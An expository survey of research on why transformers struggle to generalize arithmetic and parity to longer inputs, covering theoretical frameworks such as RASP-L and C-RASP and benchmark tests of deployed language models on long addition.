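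Certain kinds of transformer can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but ordinary training rarely finds weights that do this for long strings. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, point to two constructions that show parity can be computed. If an attention head gives every position the same weight, its output is the share of ones in the string, which is 3/4 for 1011. A network that also has the length can get the count, 3, and then only needs to decide whether it is odd. Changing a single 0 to a 1 changes the answer, but it moves the share by only 0.1 in a string of ten bits and by 0.001 in a string of a thousand.

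### Short programs in the transformer's own language

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. They wrote solutions to tasks in RASP-L, a small programming language based on RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute. Each line of a RASP-L program needs at most one transformer layer, and can either change every token separately or gather information from earlier tokens as attention does. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

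RASP-L also limits what a program can do with positions. It can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't halve a position or subtract one from another. Position codes that support such arithmetic on 20 tokens may not support it on 50.

According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data will probably handle longer inputs if

- a single transformer can solve the task at every length,
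- a short RASP-L program describes that solution, and
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs.

This rests on the simple idea that transformers learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. They would then resemble a learner that always chooses the smallest machine, except that "small" here means easy for a transformer to represent. The researchers use this idea to make predictions and don't claim that the trained weights look like the program.

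One task was counting from one number to another, so a model given 2 and 5 should write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this at any length by finding the two endpoints, then repeatedly adding one to the last number written until it reaches the second endpoint. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 100. Models trained only on sequences of one length failed on longer ones, as the third condition predicts.

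How a model can copy a string depends on whether symbols repeat. If every symbol is different, the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original and write the one that follows it. With only two symbols, the last one written appears in many places, so the model has to keep track of positions. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly but failed on longer strings made from two symbols.

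### Why ordinary addition fails and a rewritten version passes

Ordinary addition is hard to express in RASP-L for two reasons. The model writes the leading digit first, but carries start from the units digit. It also has to find the digits of each column, whose positions change with the length of the numbers, and this requires a kind of arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. In the experiments, models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

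During training, the researchers filled the model's whole context with separate examples and shifted them at random. This trained every position code, so untrained positions can't explain this result.

Reversing the answer and labelling the digits with index hints removes both problems. In that format, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7=b1a9. Suppose the model has written b1 and now needs the tens digit:

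1. The letter before b is a, so it writes a.
2. It finds the digits after the earlier a's, which are 5 and 3.
3. It finds the digits after the earlier b's, which are 4 and 7, and the 1 it has just written. Since 4 + 7 is more than 1, the units column produced a carry.
4. It writes 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

The third step works in every column because the two digits add up to more than the written digit exactly when the column produces a carry. The same few steps work for numbers of any length, and the model finds everything it needs by matching symbols.

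Zhou and colleagues also wrote a RASP-L program for labelled addition in the usual order, but it was much longer. The first digit of the answer depends on whether a carry arrives from the right. A program can check this without a loop by finding the nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9 and testing whether they add up to 10 or more.

On random sums, labelled addition extended to longer numbers in both the usual and reversed digit orders. The researchers then tested sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1,000. Most of the 20 reversed-order runs solved 50-digit sums perfectly once the training length passed 40 digits, but runs in the usual order failed beyond the training length. Those runs succeeded only after the researchers made long carry chains as common as short ones in the training data.

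These results are good evidence for the conjecture because it predicted the effects of changes in format, including one that hurt performance. Written steps helped with parity but made it harder to find the most common symbol in a list, a task that already had a short program without them.

Even when a short program can solve a task, a transformer may not easily learn the computation it describes. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) expect a large transformer with random starting weights to mix that computation with many others. The lack of a known short program is also weak evidence on its own that a transformer will fail at a task, since one may exist that nobody has thought of.

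### A version that allows proofs

To prove that a task has no short program, researchers need a precise definition of the language, and RASP-L didn't have a complete one. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used a related language, C-RASP, whose central operation is counting:

C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i at which B(j) is true

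B can be any condition the program has already worked out, such as "this symbol is an opening bracket". A program can add counts, multiply them by fixed numbers and compare them. For example, brackets are balanced if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. A transformer can obtain these counts by giving equal attention to all tokens so far. But C-RASP can't express parity for strings of every length, because comparing counts doesn't determine whether a count is odd.

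The main theorem of Huang and colleagues is about an idealised learner. To choose a transformer for inputs of up to 100 tokens, for example, the learner sees the correct output for every input of up to 50 tokens. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks the simplest, or one nearly as simple. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

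The researchers proved that if one rule of a certain kind solves the task at every length, then beyond some input length, the transformer this learner chooses from the shorter half of the inputs is also correct on the longer half. The rule can use position only through a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval or through the distance to nearby tokens. Many C-RASP programs meet these conditions. The proof works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and sufficiently long inputs rule out the wrong ones.

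The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. It also assumes training on every short input and a search over all possible transformers, whereas real training uses a sample of inputs and gradient descent. Ordinary training also has no explicit penalty for attention between distant positions, though the researchers argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect. Their experiments on a range of tasks matched the predictions, so the theory appears useful even where its assumptions don't hold.

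### How long the training inputs must be

In 2025, Izzo and colleagues gave the first such lengths for idealised transformers with one or two layers. They argue that a short input can often stand in for a long one. If a layer just averages its input, a string of 1,000 bits with 700 ones has the same effect as a string of ten bits with seven ones, so a model that is right about the short string must also be right about the long one.

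For one layer at limited precision, a sufficient training length grows in proportion to

L² Δ⁷ s⁶ τ² / ε²

Here L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the interval at which the position pattern repeats, s is the number of different symbols, τ is how far back the model uses exact distances, and ε is the allowed error. There is also a minimum length that depends on the precision and on how clearly attention separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Halving the allowed error multiplies the length by four, and doubling the repeat interval multiplies it by 128. These are upper limits, so the length a model needs may be much smaller.

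In experiments on tasks such as averaging every fifth bit, the error levelled off as the test strings got longer, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer. Models fail much more severely at adding numbers, where their performance collapses.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) rules out a general formula for deeper models. It considers a learner that knows the maximum size of the correct C-RASP program and sees every string up to some length, with the right answer for each. If that length is enough to separate any two different programs up to that size, the learner can find the right rule by elimination. The paper proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the program size, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

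The proof turns equations into strings. To represent 2 × 3 = 6, a string can have two x's followed by three blocks of two z's, and a C-RASP program can check this layout by counting. By combining such checks, the researchers built programs that accept a string only if a system of equations has a whole-number solution. With a formula for the sufficient length, a computer could determine whether any such system has a solution by trying all strings up to that length, but Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every system.

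A sufficient length exists for each program size, but it grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. The result also covers transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, as real hardware does, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, the number in the rule "at least 1,048,576 a's" takes only 21 binary digits to write, but no string shorter than 1,048,576 symbols distinguishes this rule from one that rejects everything.

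This means no general formula can give developers a safe and practical training length based on a model's size. But the theorem is about the worst rule of a given size, and it doesn't show that addition needs very long examples.

Seeing every string up to an exponential length would also take an enormous number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that far fewer examples are enough for two restricted forms of C-RASP. The learner needs only strings with a short description, such as "a thousand a's, then a b", and their number grows exponentially with the size of the program.

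Zetzsche and colleagues used this to explain an apparent exception. If a string can contain at most 50 ones, C-RASP can express parity by listing the even counts, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed on longer strings with the same limit. In experiments, they failed. The parity program has to list 26 cases (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), while a program for "more than 50 ones" needs only the number 50, which has six binary digits. As the limit rises, the number of examples that guarantees success therefore grows exponentially for parity but much more slowly for the counting task, on which transformers handled longer strings almost perfectly. The explanation fits the results, but the figure for parity is an upper bound, and Zetzsche and colleagues didn't prove that parity needs that many examples.

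Henry and colleagues, whose experiments compared a few long strings with many short ones, also derived a limit on the error that combines both quantities:

error on longer strings ≤ M / (N × a)

N is the number of training strings, and M depends mainly on the sizes of the model and of the correct rule. The chance a comes from tracking the trained model and the correct rule as both process the same string. In the transformers studied, this comparison moves through at most C stages and never goes back. With s different symbols, each new symbol moves it forward with a probability of at least 1/s until it reaches a final stage. The quantity a is the chance that a random string is long enough, and has the right symbols in the right order, to advance the comparison C times.

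The next table works this out for an invented case with two symbols and 20 stages.

| Training length | Chance of 20 advances | Strings needed, compared with very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0 | no guarantee with any number |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about a million times as many |
| 25 | 0.2% | 490 times |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20 times |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 times |
| 60 | 99.7% | about the same |

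Making the training strings longer than about 40 symbols helps little. The theorem assumes random strings, limited precision and no position encoding. It also assumes a learner that tries random weights until it finds a set that fits every example, instead of using gradient descent. The formula shows how the length and number of training strings trade off, but its constants are too large for a developer to use it to choose a length for a real model.

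### Why gradient descent misses parity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, looked for the obstacle in training. Their explanation uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length n.

In parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n, the number of bits. The average is lower for majority, the task of deciding whether there are more ones than zeros. With three bits, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three flips change it for each of the other six strings. The average is therefore (2 × 0 + 6 × 2) / 8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for parity. With 101 bits, it is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

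High sensitivity makes good weights hard to find. Attention averages over many tokens, so flipping one bit barely changes its output. Later layers have to magnify that small difference to reverse the answer, which also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers can fit such functions only in steep minima, where the loss is low but rises sharply if the weights change slightly. Gradient descent can easily step over such narrow minima. In their experiments, the loss around trained solutions became steeper as parity strings got longer but changed little for majority.

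Writing out the running parity avoids the problem because each step then depends on only two bits. Bavandpour and colleagues report that this makes the minima much less steep.

The theory doesn't explain why models fail at addition. In a random binary sum, each digit of the answer depends directly on two input bits. Long carry chains are rare, so carries from lower columns add at most two to the digit's average sensitivity, and the total stays below four however long the numbers are. This bound follows from the definition of average sensitivity and is not a result from the paper.

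### The globality barrier

Abbe and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the overall count of each token, give a usable hint about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if this number stays constant as inputs grow.

They illustrate this with a task about connected points. The input lists the connections, which form either one loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points, and the model must determine whether two given points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. For a similar task with three loops, the researchers proved that gradient descent cannot efficiently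 do better than guessing, assuming random starting weights and a network of limited size. They haven't proved the conjecture in general.

Globality and sensitivity lead to opposite predictions about parity. Parity has the lowest possible globality degree because the number of ones determines the answer, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer can learn it. But its average sensitivity is the highest possible, which suggests it should be hard to learn. Small transformers often fail to learn parity even on short strings, which supports the prediction from sensitivity. However, the larger pretrained models that Anil and colleagues tested learned it almost perfectly at familiar lengths, so high sensitivity doesn't make parity impossible to learn.

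Extra room for intermediate steps overcomes the globality barrier only if the training data shows the model what to write there. The most successful format made each step depend only on the previous one. With this format, models trained on 10-digit addition could add 18-digit numbers, and with a different way of writing the sums, models trained on 4 digits reached 26. On parity, models went from 30 bits to 50 or 55.

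### Seven theories on the same tasks

In October 2026, Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson compared seven theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They worked out what each theory predicts for 19 task settings, then trained small transformers to see which predictions were right. For the length test, the models were trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on inputs of up to 256. The researchers ran 27 configurations (three model sizes with nine position encodings) with five seeds each. They counted a setting as solved if at least one trained model scored 90% or more at every tested size, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

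The length test covered 16 of the 19 settings. The table shows what each theory predicts for parity and binary addition, and how many of its predictions were right.

| Theory | How it describes the limits of a transformer | Parity | Binary addition | Right on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | it counts over everything read so far | hard | hard | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | each attention head selects a single token | hard | hard | 10 of 16 |
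| AC⁰ | a circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | hard | easy | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuit with gates that can also count | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | many computers that exchange limited messages | easy | easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | only limited information passes from earlier text to later text | easy | hard | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | training misses functions that depend on too many bits | hard | easy | 5 of the 6 it covers |

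No configuration generalized to longer inputs on parity or binary addition. C-RASP's predictions were the most accurate overall, but always predicting failure would have been right in 10 of the 16 settings. One of C-RASP's correct predictions of success, for brackets nested to any depth, depended on a single successful run out of 135.

C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth, which the models learned at familiar sizes but failed at larger ones. It also predicted failure on a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came next, but five of the 27 configurations succeeded at larger sizes. The second error reflects a limit of C-RASP, which counts over all the earlier tokens and, unlike attention, has no efficient way to select one by its content. The researchers proved that, for one family of lookup tasks with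 labels of m bits, a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ / m, while a single attention head needs a width that grows only in proportion to m.

None of the theories accounts for the effect of position encoding. Models handled longer inputs on the bracket task with unlimited depth only when they had no position encoding, while on the symbol-finding task they needed encodings based on distance. Predictions of failure were generally more reliable than predictions of success. A task often counts as easy in these theories because someone can construct suitable weights by hand, but training won't necessarily find them.

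### A correct prediction with the wrong cause

No C-RASP program can compute parity for strings of every length, so the theory predicts that parity is hard. But the networks in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* couldn't even fit their eight-bit training strings. At that length, a C-RASP program only has to check whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. So although the prediction was correct, the limit behind it can't explain this failure. The researchers suspect that sensitivity is closer to the real cause.

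Successful training on short strings isn't always enough for a model to handle longer ones. Anil and colleagues' models learned parity at familiar lengths but still failed on longer strings. A large network that can't extend what it learned from short strings fails the length test for a different reason than a small network that can't fit the short strings.

What might help depends on the cause. If no weights can express a rule at every length, the model needs a different architecture or written steps. If suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them, more informative examples may be enough, as they were for finding a connection in a list. Binary addition may be such a case, since accuracy at familiar sizes was still rising with more data.

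## Tests of deployed language models

For most deployed models, outsiders don't know how long the sums in the training data were. A 40-digit sum may be longer than any of them, or the data may include thousands of that length. Tests of these models can therefore show how accuracy changes with length, but not whether a given sum is longer than any in the training data.

Most of the detailed tests also cover models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since outperformed. The results are now useful mainly for showing what kinds of mistakes those models made.

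### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a test of seven systems released in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked the systems to reply with just the sum. They ignored commas when grading, and if a reply contained several numbers, they accepted it if any one was correct. Other wordings of the question did not produce significantly better results.

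Every model without access to a programming tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. GPT-5 made by far the fewest mistakes and was at least roughly 70% accurate at every length. The decline was much slower than in small transformers, whose accuracy can drop from nearly 100% to zero when the numbers get two digits longer.

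The instructions limit the reply to just the answer, but some of these models can produce hidden reasoning before they reply. Bie and colleagues don't report how much reasoning each model did, so the scores don't measure what a network can do in a single pass.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits match a sum in which one number has shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

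The other kind of error is a wrong carry from a column that totals 9 or 10. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a one is carried and the answer is 30. A model that misses the carry starts its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9 and the answer is 29, but a model that carries anyway starts with a 3.

| Model | Digits per token | Wrong answers explained by the two errors | Usual shift in misaligned answers |
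|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 (inferred) | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | in either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (inferred) | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (inferred) | 60.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were in borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, a few of them thousands of digits long.

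The sizes of the usual shifts suggest that misalignment is related to tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to move a number by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. In each case, that is the length of a full token. GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. At other lengths, the last token holds only one or two digits, which changes the place value of all the tokens before it. In 123456, the first token, 123, represents thousands, but in 1234567 it represents tens of thousands. Grouping digits can't be the whole cause, though, because the models with one digit per token made more misalignment errors overall.

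The carry errors are concentrated where the next column totals 9 or 10, which fits the approximate methods that researchers have found inside language models. A model that writes its answer from the left has to estimate each carry before writing the digits to its right. A rough estimate is enough when the next column totals 4 or 15, but it can easily go wrong at 9 or 10. Occasional slips in applying the column rule would not be expected to cluster at those totals.

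Within the borderline columns, however, the errors look much like independent slips. About one column in five is borderline, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15. Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and compared the position of the first carry error with the pattern expected from independent slips. The two matched closely for Gemma 3 27B and less closely for some of the other models, several of which were less likely to fail at the last borderline column.

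Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on error-prone strategies instead of a reliable implementation of addition, and the evidence supports this for the models they tested. A strategy that fails in a small share of borderline columns will fail more often on longer sums, whatever the training data contained, so the evidence doesn't indicate a maximum length.

### Replacing digits with letters

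Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, looked for signs that models lack the rule for addition even when they get sums right. Their problems had numbers of up to 20 digits, and the models could write out their steps. One test replaced the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 478 + 256 = 734 became hyr + ave = yih. The prompt included instructions for adding column by column, two worked examples and the full addition table in letters, with entries such as r + e = dh (8 + 6 = 14).

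| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy with letters of 7.5% or less, but its full results include several higher scores. The drop is still very large, and Yan and colleagues take it as evidence that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule.

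That conclusion goes too far. A pocket calculator would fail the letter test completely, although it adds ordinary numbers correctly. The prompt states the rule, so the models didn't fail because they lacked it. With letters, a model has to look up every pair in an unfamiliar table, then look up another pair to add the carry. Tokenisation probably makes this harder, because language models often read several letters as one token, so "ave" may not reach the network as three separate symbols.

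One of the paper's breakdowns suggests that errors in these steps could account for much of the decline with length. Qwen2.5-7B got 55% of the letter sums right with one to three digits, 24% with four to six, 9% with seven to nine and 4% with ten to twelve. A constant error rate of about 26% per column would produce almost the same scores. But this is weak evidence, because another breakdown in the paper gives much lower scores for what appears to be the same test.

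The test does show that the models' skill at addition depends heavily on familiar symbols. In another version, which used ordinary digits with changed meanings, Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3% of one- to three-digit sums right, compared with 55% with letters. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this, since the digits themselves were familiar. The usual meanings the model learned for them seem to interfere.

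Fine-tuning didn't remove this dependence on notation. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy on them rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums with letters in place of digits fell to zero. Training on the letter sums raised accuracy on them to 31%, but the model could no longer add ordinary numbers. A person who understood column addition would expect practice in one notation to help at least a little with the other.

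### Switching the order of the numbers

Yan and colleagues also checked whether models that solved A + B could solve B + A. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights failed this test on an average of about 20% of 50,000 pairs when they always picked the most probable token. Any adder that makes mistakes will sometimes get only one order right, so these failures don't necessarily show that the rule is missing. To see whether the failures were stable, the researchers let the models pick tokens at random and required the same outcome in all ten attempts. The average failure rate then fell to about 0.1%.

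A third test was based on the assumption that accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer. Yan and colleagues report that many models got worse at four to six digits and better again at eight to ten, which they attribute to learned patterns tied to particular lengths. In their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B, however, accuracy fell from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine, stayed there up to 13 digits and then fell again. GPT-5's better results at multiples of three digits show that uneven accuracy can come from the way a tokeniser splits numbers, so uneven accuracy alone does not show that a model lacks the rule.

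### Giving the model a procedure

If a model's own method is unreliable, it might do better with an explicit one. Barman and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the column-by-column procedure on which Qwen3-32B fell from 90% at 5 digits to 39% at 35. At each step, the model had to write down what was left of the two numbers, the carry and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, the correct record is:

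| First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The last carry then goes in front, and the answer is 112.

The procedure helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. Without it, the model got 26% of the same 35-digit sums right when asked for the answer alone and 14% when asked to plan and work step by step in its own way. The other four models did worse with the procedure than with the better of the two simpler prompts at all but one of the lengths compared. Yan and colleagues similarly found that explaining column addition in the prompt usually lowered the accuracy of small open models.

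Qwen3-32B's intermediate steps show that it was not really following the procedure. It removed the last digits of the two numbers correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but it wrote the correct new carry in only 49%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. It wrote the correct new digit of the answer in 14%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the answer at every step and finished with a record that would give 100,000, but then wrote the correct answer, 96,460.

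Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps. The paper's main text reports 24 completely correct records at five digits, but its appendix reports none.

The correct answers must therefore have come mostly from some other calculation, and the decline with length largely reflects the limits of that calculation. The test is good evidence that Qwen3-32B couldn't carry out this written procedure reliably, even on short sums, but much weaker evidence about whether the model follows a rule when it adds using its own method. Barman and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning mode, so the result doesn't show how well it would have followed the procedure if it could reason and check its work.

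### What reasoning and programs change

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared performance with and without reasoning on the same prompts. The researchers trained small transformers and also tested five pretrained models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 27 versions of their tasks. They did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash on binary addition. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples of size 12. The test inputs ranged from size 8 to 128.

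With reasoning switched off, the models reliably solved only two kinds of task at the largest sizes. They could tell whether every bit in a string was a 1 and whether a particular connection appeared in a list. They failed at some tasks that small transformers had learned from scratch, such as deciding whether at least half the bits in a string were 1s. A general limit of transformers therefore can't explain these failures. The researchers suggest that tokenisation and differences in training may be responsible.

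With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. These included parity, which the small transformers couldn't learn even for eight-bit strings.

Binary addition remained an exception. Depending on how the sums were written, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of them, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. Excluding those replies would have raised its accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some middle lengths, but GPT-5 would still have missed the 90% standard at 128 bits. A 128-bit number has at most 39 decimal digits, and GPT-5 got most decimal sums of that length right in Bie and colleagues' test, so the size of the numbers was evidently not the main obstacle. The binary version has more than three times as many columns, and a long string of zeros and ones has few distinctive features for tracking position.

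A model can solve the problem more directly by writing and running a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system in Bie and colleagues' test whose accuracy didn't drop significantly with length. The model still has to copy the numbers correctly. To add two 100-digit numbers, it must copy 200 digits into the program and about 100 digits of the result into its answer. This is clearly the better method for anyone who needs the right answer, but it doesn't show that the network has learned to add.

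### Models from late 2026

The newest models make far fewer mistakes. *Sketchpad* (November 2026) tested eleven systems on 220 problems chosen in advance. The problems involved adding numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits or multiplying numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, and its three mistakes were all in sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. The test included 20 sums at each of those two lengths, so if each wrong answer came from an error in one column, the model made about one error per 9,000 columns. The wrong answers were complete and looked just like the correct ones, so a user would have to check the sums to find them.

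Only Sketchpad itself got a perfect score. It uses a small model that can read images to work through a calculation step by step. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153, for example, takes 56 steps. At each step the model is given only a small part of the work, and longer numbers add more steps without making each one harder. The model's least certain addition was 5 + 6 with no carry coming in, where by the paper's measure it still assigned the right answer about 20 times the probability of the next most likely one.

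No comparable results seem to have been published for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so errors in long unaided sums are a poor measure of such a system's mathematical ability.

Other models still lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), also from November, tested three versions of a model from different stages of its later training. All three got 97.7% to 99.6% of two-digit sums right but did worse at four and six digits. They solved only 66% to 74% of a set of sums with distracting carries, but at least 96.8% of the sums built to contain long carry chains. The long chains may have been easier because they were more regular, as in 9,999 + 1.

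*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a deployed transformer can carry out a better method of addition than the one it learned. The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, which had to answer without writing any steps. It became less accurate as the numbers grew from 1 to 30 digits, and so did a version fine-tuned on sums of up to 12 digits. An AI agent then wrote new weights directly into the model instead of training it. The agent could run the model only on sums of up to 12 digits, though it saw overall scores for longer ones. In all ten attempts, including some with a smaller model, the edited model answered all 100 test sums correctly at each length up to 30 digits.

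With the new weights, the network first determines how long the numbers are, then uses that to find the two digits in each column. Neither ordinary training nor fine-tuning had produced weights that did this reliably for 30-digit numbers, although the network was large enough to do it.

Even these weights don't implement the full rule. In every version, a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 can cause a mistake; the exact number depends on the attempt. Only about one random test sum in 10,000 contains a run of five, so the models could get all 3,000 test sums right and still fail on a much shorter sum that contains a long enough run.
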